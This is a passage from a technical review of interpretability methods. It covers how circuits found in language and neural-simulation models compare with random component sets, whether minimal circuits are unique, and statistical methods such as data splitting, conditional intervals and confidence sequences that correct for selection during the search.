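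Xu recommends at least five random sets when the control has a large or surprising effect, and considers one adequate when the effect is small. I doubt that one is adequate even then, because other random sets may have much larger effects. For sequences in Pythia 1B, the first random set lowered the model's score by only 3.4 points. Ten sets lowered it by 21 points on average, and one of them lowered it by 73, almost twice as much as the chosen heads did.

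Xu also advises researchers to try several attention patterns and accept the one whose heads have the largest advantage over random ones. This additional search modestly inflates the measured advantage. If four patterns were equally good, the chosen one's advantage would look about one standard error too large. Measuring that advantage again with fresh prompts and new random sets would remove the bias.

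### Neurons that predict false answers

The outcome can also depend on how many components researchers choose. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) looked for neurons whose activity at the end of a question predicts whether a language model will answer it falsely. They used 8,000 prompts for each model, all versions of Mistral, Qwen and Llama with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to rank neurons by how much their contribution differed, on average, between true and false answers. They then trained linear classifiers on the top-ranked neurons using other sets of questions.

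At each of seven sizes from 4 to 256 neurons, they compared the chosen set with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. On trivia questions, the chosen neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, the results were mixed:

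| Model | Sizes at which the chosen neurons beat the random average on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Mistral | up to 64 |
| Llama | up to 128, slightly |
| Qwen | none |

Random sets of thousands of neurons did slightly better than chosen sets of neurons in a test by Derogar Odolou and colleagues. They drew the random neurons from all layers and used cross-validation on the kind of prompts they had used for the ranking. The average AUC was 0.829 for the random sets and 0.825 for the chosen neurons in Mistral, 0.753 and 0.738 in Qwen, and 0.768 and 0.753 in Llama.

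The ranking was informative, since classifiers trained on the lowest-ranked neurons did little better than chance. But many of the top-ranked neurons probably carry the same information, while a random set of several thousand carries more varied information. Selection bias can't explain the result, because the researchers evaluated the classifiers on prompts not used to rank the neurons. They did no ablations, so these results concern how well the neurons predict the coming answer, not whether they cause it.

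### Parts that stay on during the search

Random sets can do well because components outside them produce the result. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, encountered this problem when they searched simulations of a fly's nervous system for small sets of neurons that could still produce the right motor output. They always kept the neurons that receive the stimulus and the motor neurons, because without them there would be no task to measure. They warn that a search result can be interpreted only alongside the performance of these fixed neurons on their own.

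One simulation covered 2,488 neurons of the nerve cord, 72 of which were fixed, meaning they were always kept. The search for a circuit got stuck after removing 276 neurons, when the loss of motor response was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is a total loss. Removing 276 neurons at random gave a loss of 0.50. If the search had continued until only the 72 fixed neurons and a few others were left, it would have seemed to find a compact circuit whatever the others were, because the loss was only 0.051 with the 72 alone.

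In the simulation of the whole central nervous system, by contrast, chosen neurons beat random ones. The 18,752 fixed neurons alone had a loss of 0.746 and failed the task in every run. Adding 93 chosen neurons reduced the loss to 0.462, while adding 788 random ones left it at 0.746 on average and 0.621 at best. The 93 are only half a percent of the final set, but they clearly matter. For a fair comparison, the random sets have to include the fixed neurons, because a set without motor neurons would fail regardless of which other neurons it contained.

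Mahdavi and colleagues found the clearest advantage for chosen components in a published simulation of walking, in which earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 145 fixed neurons and three others. The circuit passed all 32 test runs, but failed all 32 when random neurons replaced those three. Sets of 221 neurons passed when they included the original three and failed otherwise, so the number of neurons made no difference.

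Studies of artificial networks also often keep some parts fixed. The 67 heads in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* did no better than random heads, or no heads, while the late layers of neurons stayed on. In the jet network, Rai and Ganguly ablated only the 16 heads, and they don't report the AUC with all 16 switched off. One of their plots shows a gain of 0.868 for the first head, but that gain is measured from zero, and guessing would already give an AUC of 0.5.

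The comparison with random sets depends on the missing number, the network's AUC without any of the 16 heads. If that AUC were 0.5, the chosen six would recover 94% of what the heads contribute, and an average random set would recover 77%. If it were 0.8, the figures would be 85% and 39%. A probe reached an AUC of 0.918 using only the network's representation of the particles before the first of these heads, so plenty of information is available to the fixed parts of the network without the heads.

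### What a win and a failure show

Beating random components on the prompts used for the search shows almost nothing, since a search among useless heads can produce the same result. If the chosen components win on fresh prompts, with the fixed parts present in both sets, they do more for the behaviour than typical components do, but they may not be the best set or the only good one. The six heads in the jet network beat random sets, yet about 320 sets are just as good. Even the three neurons in the walking simulation have been compared with only a few of the roughly 15 billion possible trios.

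If the chosen components don't beat random ones, this undermines the claim that these particular components carry the behaviour, but they may still be important. OLMo's first-layer heads are indispensable for continuing sequences, but so are many of their neighbours. Redundancy can also hide a component's role. The Name Movers in GPT-2 small have backups, so they might not beat random heads in a test of necessity.

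Testing several set sizes helps explain why chosen components fail to beat random ones. If the chosen components are clearly better in small sets but their advantage shrinks as the sets grow, as it did for the neurons on trivia questions, the information is probably spread across many components and the search has found an efficient sample of them. If they never beat random ones on fresh prompts of the same kind, and the fixed parts can't do the task alone, the search has probably picked up noise.

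## Is the smallest set the only one that works?

Ten chosen heads can beat random heads on fresh prompts even if another ten would have done just as well. In that case, we learn little about any one head from its being in the chosen set, since it may have been picked in a near-tie. Statisticians call a similar problem the Rashomon effect. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, models with almost the same accuracy can differ in how important a variable is, and even in whether its effect is positive or negative. Here the alternatives are sets of components within a single network rather than separate models.

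### Two meanings of "minimal"

Researchers who call a circuit minimal may mean that no component can be removed from it, or that no smaller set works. Hadad and colleagues show the difference with a toy network of six components. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of its components equal 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| A | x₂ |
| B | x₁ |
| C | x₁ |
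| D | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| E | same as D |
| F | always 0 |

B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the network always outputs x₂. The set {A, B, C} also outputs x₂, and removing any one of the three breaks it, but removing B and C together leaves A, which works alone. The pairs {B, D}, {B, E}, {C, D} and {C, E} also work. Nothing can be removed from any of these pairs without breaking it, yet each is twice as large as {A}. The network therefore has five working sets from which nothing can be removed, and {A} is the smallest.

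Greedy forward selection stops as soon as the set passes the threshold, so its last pick was needed, but earlier picks may have become redundant. Repeated rounds of backward elimination prune the set until no single component can be removed, although a pair might still be removable, like B and C above.

To guarantee that no group can be removed either, researchers need a score for which adding components never makes a passing set fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single round of pruning is then enough. If a component stayed because the set failed without it, that component is still needed at the end, because later removals can't make a failing set pass. Faithfulness scores often violate this condition because adding some heads lowers the score. Hadad and colleagues describe a stricter test that satisfies it, in which the circuit must match the network for every value that the ablated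 components could take over a range of inputs. This test is slow to run. For a small digit-recognition network, certifying a circuit against all such values took about 12 minutes, while ordinary pruning took a fraction of a second.

Even with exact scores, greedy selection followed by pruning can miss the smallest set. Suppose a behaviour covers ten kinds of prompts, and a set passes if its heads handle all ten between them:

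| Head | Kinds of prompts it handles |
|---|---|
| P | 3 to 8 |
| Q | 1 to 5 |
| R | 6 to 10 |
| S | 1, 2 and 9 |

The search picks P first. It then picks S, which adds three kinds, while Q or R would add only two, and it finally picks R. Pruning can't remove any of these three heads, but Q and R alone would have been enough.

To find the smallest set, Hadad and colleagues start from the groups of components whose ablation breaks the behaviour. Every working set must contain at least one member of every such group. In the example, ablating R breaks the behaviour, and so does ablating Q and S together, or P and Q together. The smallest set with a member from each of these groups is Q and R. If the researcher has found only some of the groups, the resulting set may be too small to work, but its size is still a lower limit for any working set. In small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues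 looked for groups of up to three components, and some of their pruned circuits were the same size as this lower limit.

### Twenty circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that do the same task with as little in common as possible. Their method gives each connection e in GPT-2 small an adjustable number lₑ, which it converts into a probability σ(lₑ) of keeping the connection. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers until a small circuit does the task with everything else set to zero, while the rest of the network fails without the circuit. To push the search away from the set R of connections in earlier circuits, they added a penalty:

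$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

where |E| is the total number of connections.

Two of the resulting Mary-and-John circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but they had only 96 connections in common, an overlap of 4.1%. That is about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of those sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%.

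They also ran the search twenty times per task, with and without the penalty. These are the results for the Mary-and-John task, with the overlap taken from separate pairs of circuits:

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two circuits | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| Average accuracy | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| Average number of connections | 929 | 987 |
| Connections in at least one of 20 circuits | 7,382 | 6,560 |
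| Connections in all 20 circuits | 11 | 20 |

Chen and colleagues take the tiny number in the last row as evidence that the circuits have no common core. But requiring a connection to appear in all twenty circuits is very strict. A connection that the search keeps 90% of the time will appear in all twenty only 12% of the time. More importantly, the 11 shared connections did the task with over 90% accuracy on their own. Most of the 900 or so connections in each circuit therefore add at most the last few points of accuracy, and two circuits can differ in hundreds of them without working differently.

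From those 11, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three connections that was 86.7% accurate by itself. It runs from the input to the first block of neurons, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. But Wang and colleagues had listed this head among those that lower the right name's logit in the intact network. With only three connections left, the head gets no information about where to attend, so it probably averages over the whole sentence. If it lowers the logit of every name in the sentence, it will lower the repeated name's most, leaving the other name, the right one, with the higher logit. The chain would then get the right answer in a way that the intact network doesn't.

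Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three connections is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the intact network left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy. It found good ones after they split the prompts by the order of the names, but the right answer is then always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name is repeated. This leaves open whether any small circuit can do the full task without the chain.

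### The theorem behind the claim

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when low-overlap circuits must exist. It assumes that components add their outputs to a running total, that their effects on the final output are roughly linear, and that the network prefers its answer by a clear margin. The proof then counts. There are so many sets of s components that, if one rounds their effects on the output to a grid, some sets must land on the same grid point. For two of these to have an overlap of at most τ, it is enough that

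$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{\left(\lceil 2sB/\delta\rceil+1\right)^{D}}>1+V_\tau$$

Here E is the number of components, B is the largest effect any component has on an output, δ is the grid spacing, D is the number of outputs to match (at least one per prompt), and V is the number of sets that overlap with a given set by more than τ.

This condition is hard to meet. In the proof, the components are whole heads and blocks of neurons, and GPT-2 small has 156 of them. For sets of ten, with B = δ and a permitted overlap of 25%, the inequality holds for three outputs but fails for four, so the proof couldn't cover a test with even four prompts.

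The counting argument also shows only that two sets have nearly the same effect as each other, which could be true of two useless sets. The conclusion that both reproduce the network's answers depends on the further assumption that pruning changes each logit by at most a small amount. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether different circuits work differently. In their copying task, the model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and should continue with the sixth. Four conditions used words from a single frequency band each, ranging from rare to common, and a fifth used a mixture. The researchers ran ACDC on three samples of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

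| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy recovered by connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71.4% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 66.9% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53.3% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 44.7% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 13.7% |

The last column is a share of the full circuits' accuracy. The shared core achieves very little of that accuracy in the largest model, again because the rule for including connections is strict. Adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M.

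The differences between circuits also didn't correspond to different jobs. Connections found only for rare words improved performance on common words almost as much. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27% of connections recurred in all three samples from the same band, yet a circuit from one sample did as well on another sample's prompts as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same tests on small networks that they had trained to follow two separate rules. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So their tests can detect a real difference in mechanism.

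The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy. They think small differences between samples determine which of two equivalent routes ACDC keeps, as with the two interchangeable heads in the OR network. But they acknowledge that their results can't show whether the intact network uses several routes or the search just has several acceptable places to stop. To find out, someone would have to ablate several of the circuits.

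### Every subset of twelve neurons

The AI company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change. Yavuz found groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, but did not test Goodfire's neurons.

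Questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" took two steps to answer. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone (who is the main character?) and copied the activations of 12 neurons into the run on the full question. The answer flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to the correct answer, "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons instead never flipped an answer.

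| Model | Questions flipped by the full group | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the logits of the right answer and the first-step answer. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz treats this result as exploratory because the cutoff of 4 was chosen after seeing the Qwen results. The same questions also recur across models, so the 28 cases are not independent.

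A pattern like this is expected when neurons' effects roughly add up, and here an additive formula explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets. If effects add up exactly, two non-overlapping subsets can both flip an answer only if the whole group moves the logits by more than twice the margin, which is easy when the margin is small. Whether a group has alternatives therefore depends partly on the researcher's criterion, and a stricter one than flipping the answer would have left fewer alternatives.

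Yavuz also used "minimal" in two senses. The original check removed one neuron at a time, and Yavuz later corrected it to require that no smaller subset flips the answer. The counts cover only subsets of the 12 neurons in each group, and the rest of the model could contain more alternatives. They are also based only on logits. When Yavuz had Qwen write out its answer to the *Lion King* question under four different four-neuron subsets, all four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

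### A circuit with no backup

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found evidence against interchangeable circuits. They studied whether a model expects a living agent or an inanimate cause. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" for one like "storm". In four models with up to 4 billion parameters, they ranked connections with EAP-IG and kept enough to reach a faithfulness of 85%. Circuits from three samples of 500 prompt pairs each overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

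They then ablated the 20 top-ranked connections from the intact network. For comparison, they ablated more than 100 other sets of 20, drawn from the next 180 connections in the ranking. Finally, they permanently removed the top 20 and searched the remaining network for a new circuit of any size.

| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Without the most damaging other 20 | Best new circuit after removing the top 20 |
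|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.016 |

When they removed the entire original circuit instead of the top 20, no new circuit scored above 0.0005.

The second column gives strong evidence that these 20 connections are far more important than others ranked just below them. The new searches add little, because the whole remaining network scored almost zero once the top 20 were removed, so there was hardly anything left to find. One of the top-ranked connections also runs from the input to the first block of neurons. Removing it could disable several later routes at once, even if those routes could substitute for each other.

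Punzo and colleagues write that their circuits should not be read as complete or unique. They say a backup might be spread over a much larger set of connections, or might show up only with different data or a different objective. The circuits failed on new sentences whose answers were names, although the full models could still do that task.

### Why the results differ

Punzo and colleagues looked for a second circuit that shares nothing with the first, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for one that shares little. Their results are compatible because a circuit without a backup can still have many variants. Chen and colleagues also required the network to fail without each circuit, and its accuracy on the Mary-and-John task fell to about 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss. By the reasoning of Hadad and colleagues, any other working circuit must include at least one of the ablated connections,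 unless extra connections were spoiling its performance. The same applies to the copying circuits, since ablating any one of the 75 reduced accuracy to almost zero. The network seems to have a few connections that every circuit needs and many that can replace each other, rather than several independent circuits for one task.

Circuits overlap much more when compared by component than by connection. The two Mary-and-John circuits shared only 4.1% of their connections but 64% of their heads and blocks of neurons. Much of that 64% is expected by chance, because each circuit touched around 70% of the network's components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. Bayat Makou and colleagues found stronger evidence of agreement when they took the connections common to all five conditions and restored every outgoing connection of the components involved. Accuracy rose by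 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The circuits shared most of the important components but differed in the connections between them. Similarly, when He and colleagues exhaustively tested sets of whole heads in GPT-2 models, one small set was clearly the best in each model. Greedy selection of heads may therefore be less prone to this problem than searches over connections.

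How much the selected circuit varies also depends on the ablation method and the scoring. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on the Mary-and-John task, changing only the order in which it tested the heads. When ablated activations were replaced with activations from corrupted prompts, about half of an average circuit's connections appeared in every run. When they were replaced with zeros, only 14% did. Stricter scoring can also reduce the variation, because fewer circuits pass. Circuits found by another method overlapped by at least 0.34 when they had to match the network's full range of predictions, but by as little as 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name.

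The search method is a more likely reason for the difference in stability than model size. Overlap fell from the smallest to the largest Pythia model, but the animacy circuits were very stable in models two to three times the size of that one. A ranking like EAP-IG's can keep both of two near-duplicates, while ACDC keeps only one. A stable ranking shows that repeating the search gives the same answer, but it doesn't rule out other answers. Nobody appears to have run a search with an overlap penalty on the animacy task.

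### What can be said about one component

If a set is one of many that work, a researcher can still claim that it is sufficient and confirm this on fresh prompts. But the researcher can't conclude that each member matters. A set of ten heads may be able to do the task even though head 7 doesn't matter, because another head would have worked equally well in its place.

Ablating a single component from the intact network tests whether it belongs to every working set. If the behaviour survives, the remaining components form a working set without it. If the behaviour fails, and adding components never breaks a working set, then every working set contains it. The test takes one ablation per component and no search. It will show that many useful components, including the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, don't belong to every working set. For those, a researcher can at most report how often they appear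 among the working sets.

Answering this question requires finding more than one set. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that aims to recover the whole family of minimal circuits instead of a single greedy solution. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend an option that takes less compute, which is to repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. This worked well in their experiments, but it can fail. If three heads are interchangeable and each search picks one at random, each head appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote discards all three even though the task needs one.

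Small samples also make alternative sets look more common than they are, because some pass the threshold by luck. The alternatives therefore need to be tested on a fresh sample as much as the original set does.

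## Statistical methods that allow for the search

An ordinary confidence interval around a chosen set's score is centred too high, because the search picked the set for a score that was high partly by chance. Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that develops tests and intervals that stay valid when researchers use the data to decide what to test. Some of these methods need more prompts, and others produce wider intervals or need an exact record of the search.

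### Choosing on one sample and scoring on another

The simplest method is data splitting, which *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces to a 1975 note by the statistician David Cox. The researcher chooses a set of heads on one sample and computes an ordinary 95% confidence interval for that set's score on the other sample. The interval will contain the set's expected score 95% of the time, however the search worked. The two samples must be independent and contain the same kind of prompt, and the researcher must not go back to the search after seeing the second score.

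The faithfulness score is a ratio of averages, so its standard error takes one extra step. For prompt i, let aᵢ be the circuit's effect, mᵢ(C) − mᵢ(∅), and let bᵢ be the intact network's effect, mᵢ(N) − mᵢ(∅). The score is f̂ = ā/b̄, and in large samples

$$\text{standard error}\approx\frac{\text{standard deviation of }(a_i-\hat f\,b_i)}{\bar b\,\sqrt n}$$

The formula needs b̄ to be many standard errors above zero.

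If a score always lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of prompts on which the circuit picks the right name, researchers can avoid the normal approximation altogether. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, suggests planning with Hoeffding's inequality, which says that an interval of ±ε holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ±0.05 with 95% confidence this comes to 738 fresh prompts. The normal approximation needs 385 at most.

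### Intervals that cover every possible choice

When fresh prompts are scarce, a researcher can instead widen the confidence intervals to allow for every choice the search could have made. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) shows how to do this for regression. A predictor can have a different coefficient in every model that includes it, so ten predictors have up to 5,120 coefficients between them. The method finds the smallest K for which, 95% of the time, all of these estimates are within K standard errors of their true values. The researcher then reports each selected coefficient with an interval of ±K standard errors. Whichever model the researcher picks, its coefficients are among the 5,120, so its intervals all contain the true values at least 95% of the time.

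The guarantee holds however the model was selected, so it covers hunches, unreported looks at the data and changes of mind as well as formal searches. It doesn't require the selected model to be correct, but it assumes fixed predictors, normal errors of equal variance, and an independent estimate of that variance. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that intervals valid for every way of selecting must cover all the coefficients at once, so narrower intervals can't give the same guarantee.

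With 20 predictors and a known error variance, K is between 3.0 and 5.6, depending on how the predictors correlate, compared with the usual 1.96. Simulation can compute K accurately for up to about 20 predictors. Berk and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the models in advance, which makes K smaller and easier to compute. According to *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013), if this size limit stays fixed, K grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of predictors.

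The same idea works for heads, using a cruder correction. Suppose a researcher searches for ten heads out of 144 and the score lies between 0 and 1. The correction has to cover all 770 trillion sets of ten, and not merely the 1,395 sets that the search scored, because the search would have scored others if an early pick had gone differently. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among 770 trillion sets changes the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality to

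$$n\ge\frac{\ln\left(2\times 7.7\times10^{14}/0.05\right)}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 7{,}600$$

That is only about ten times the 738 prompts needed for a single frozen set, because the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of sets. With 288 heads there would be about 1,200 times as many sets, but the required sample would grow by only 19%.

The drawback is that the search has to use all 7,600 prompts, which takes 10.6 million runs of the ablated network. Searching on 1,000 prompts and then scoring the chosen heads, without changing them, on 738 others takes 1.4 million. Using the wide interval makes sense if nobody can write more prompts or remember exactly how the heads were chosen.

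### Intervals that follow the path of the search

If the search followed fixed rules, the researcher can work out which other samples would have led to the same choice and compare the result only with those. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) does this for forward stepwise regression. Its example uses data on 67 prostate cancer patients, with eight predictors of a blood marker. Ordinary tests find the first four predictors significant at the 5% level as they enter the model, but the corrected tests find only two of them significant. The p-value of the third rises from 0.019 to 0.184.

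The method works because the choices made during the search can be written as linear inequalities. For example, forward stepwise regression picks predictor 3 first if it fits the outcome better than every other predictor, and each of these comparisons is linear in the outcome data once the signs of the coefficients are fixed. Given the inequalities, the estimate follows a normal distribution cut off at two computable limits. If the errors are normal with known variance, the resulting p-values are exact for any sample size.

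Extending this to heads takes a short derivation, which no published study appears to have tried on a real network. Let A₁ to A₁₀ be the average scores of the sets that the search built, one for each round. In each round, the winning set scored at least as high as every rival. The search therefore took this path if and only if

$$D_j=A_t-R_j\ge 0$$

for every rival set j, where Rⱼ is the rival's average score and t is its round. There were 143 rivals in the first round, 142 in the second, and so on down to 134, which makes 1,385 inequalities. All of them are linear in averages over prompts. By the central limit theorem, those averages are jointly close to normal in large samples, and the researcher can estimate their covariances from the scores on individual prompts.

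Let T = A₁₀ be the final score, s its standard error and θ its expected value. Split each margin Dⱼ into a part that moves with T and a part that is independent of it. The first part changes by ρⱼ = Cov(Dⱼ, T)/Var(T) for each unit of T. Holding the second part fixed, the inequalities hold exactly when T lies between

$$L=\max_{\rho_j>0}\left(T-\frac{D_j}{\rho_j}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad U=\min_{\rho_j<0}\left(T-\frac{D_j}{\rho_j}\right)$$

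L is the lowest that the final score could have been before some rival won a round. Given the path and these limits, T is a normal variable cut off at L and U, so

$$F(\theta)=\frac{\Phi\left(\frac{T-\theta}{s}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{L-\theta}{s}\right)}{\Phi\left(\frac{U-\theta}{s}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{L-\theta}{s}\right)}$$

is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 when θ is the true score. The 95% interval contains every θ for which F(θ) is between 0.025 and 0.975. Leeb and Pötscher's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the researcher never estimates how much the search distorted the score, and instead tries each possible θ in turn.

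Suppose a search has a single round, the best head scores 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, and the heads' errors are independent. Then L is the runner-up's score, and there is no upper limit.

| Runner-up's score | 95% interval for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| 0.28 | −0.17 to 0.39 |

The ordinary interval is 0.20 to 0.40, so the correction ranges from none when one component clearly scores highest to very large when the top components nearly tie. The last interval depends on the shape of the normal curve about nine standard deviations from its centre, where an approximation based on a few hundred prompts is unreliable.

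Correlation between the candidates helps a lot. If the winner's and runner-up's errors have a correlation of 0.9, ρ is 0.1. L then falls to 0.30 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.10 in the closest case, and the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. Correlations this high are plausible in a greedy search, but any of the 1,385 inequalities could set the limit.

Stopping at a threshold can make the interval too wide to be useful. If the search stops because the score has reached 0.85, then T ≥ 0.85 is added to the list and L is at least 0.85. Searches that stop this way usually end just above the threshold. With a final score of 0.86 and a standard error of 0.05, the interval would extend down to about −0.06.

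The inequalities stay linear even when the faithfulness score is a ratio of averages. Every set's score has the same denominator on a given sample, so ranking sets by score is the same as ranking them by m(C). The condition that the score reaches 0.85 is also linear, because it means that the average of aᵢ − 0.85bᵢ is at least zero. The final score is a ratio, but the researcher can test any proposed value f₀ by checking whether the average of aᵢ − f₀bᵢ could be zero, and keep the values that pass. Averaging the ratios of individual prompts causes more trouble, because a few extreme ratios can make the averages far from normal, even though the averages are linear.

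The conditional interval requires no extra prompts, but the researcher has to store every score from the search and follow its rules exactly. Dropping one head because it looked odd would invalidate the list of inequalities. The interval also conditions on more than it needs to, such as the order in which the heads entered. Tibshirani and colleagues warn that extra conditioning generally makes intervals wider.

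### Why splitting usually wins

Perry and colleagues compared widened intervals with several alternatives in three settings. One setting, picking the largest of many independent normal estimates, closely matches the first round of a greedy search. A widened interval keeps the inflated estimate at its centre, so it must extend far enough down to reach the true value and then extends just as far up unnecessarily. They show that when the true effects are all equal, the bias at the centre grows at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. In their simulations with 100 candidates, even the narrowest valid interval with that centre was wider than an interval that corrected for the selection. In another setting, the ideal widened interval was narrower, but nobody knows how to compute it.

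Data thinning is an alternative to sample splitting for data that can't be split. The researcher adds random noise to the estimates, uses the noisy version to choose components, and then estimates their effects from a second version whose errors are independent of the first version's. If the noise has the same variance as the estimates, both versions have twice the original variance. Splitting prompts into two equal halves also doubles the variance of the averages, but it doesn't require normal errors or a known variance.

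Perry and colleagues didn't test greedy searches, but the example with one round suggests the same conclusion. Splitting the same prompts in half would give an interval 0.28 wide whatever the runner-up scored. The conditional interval was 0.20 wide with a clear winner and 0.55 wide with a near-tie. Splitting seems the better default because the later picks of a greedy search are often near-ties and most prompts are easy to generate.

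### Intervals that survive repeated checking

Even after fixing the set of components, a researcher can reach a wrong conclusion by checking the score every hundred prompts and stopping when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. If the researcher checks often enough, some interval will miss the true score.

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, uses confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true score. A simple way to build one is to give the interval at sample size n a 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) chance of missing the true score, because these chances add up to 0.05 over all n. With 2,000 prompts, the resulting interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 from Hoeffding's inequality when the sample size is fixed in advance.

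A second method gives a much narrower interval when the score varies little. For each possible value of the true score, it follows an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against that value after every prompt. The interval excludes each value whose gambler has reached 20 units. If a value is correct, its gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, as in the certificates of He and colleagues.

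Asiaee applied both constructions to Mary-and-John circuits in GPT-2 small. The score, limited to between 0 and 1, was the share of the behaviour restored when the circuit's activations from a normal prompt replaced those in a corrupted run.

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Prompts to certify 90% (simple) | Prompts to certify 90% (betting) | Prompts to certify 95% (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
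| 3 | 0.964 | more than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | more than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

It took only 102 prompts to certify that the 13-head circuit had a recovery of at least 90%. Three of those heads did nearly as well on their own, so the certificate is no evidence that the other ten are needed. A certificate also applies only to the intervention the researcher declared. In a digit-recognition network, one simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between images, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

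These intervals account for checking one claim repeatedly, but not for choosing among many claims. Asiaee warns that uncorrected intervals will be optimistic if researchers scan many components or circuits and report the best. Researchers should either correct for the number of candidates or say that they haven't, according to Asiaee. The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of candidates. For 144 single heads and a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would then require 2.3 times as many prompts as it would without the correction. No correction is needed for a set of components that is fixed before being scored on new prompts.

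### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A researcher with thousands of features may want a list that is mostly right and not care how the listed features perform as a set. The false discovery rate is the expected share of mistakes on such a list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls it with knockoffs, which are fake copies of the features.

The study covered the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It generated a knockoff for each feature without using the labels, so that the knockoffs had the same correlations as the originals. It then trained one classifier on all 1,024 columns to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each feature's score W was the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large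 negative scores estimates how many of the large positive scores are luck. The procedure finds the smallest cutoff t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{W\le -t\}}{\#\{W\ge t\}}\le 0.10$$

and keeps the features with W ≥ t. It kept 129. This means that at most 11 features lost to their knockoffs by as much as the cutoff.

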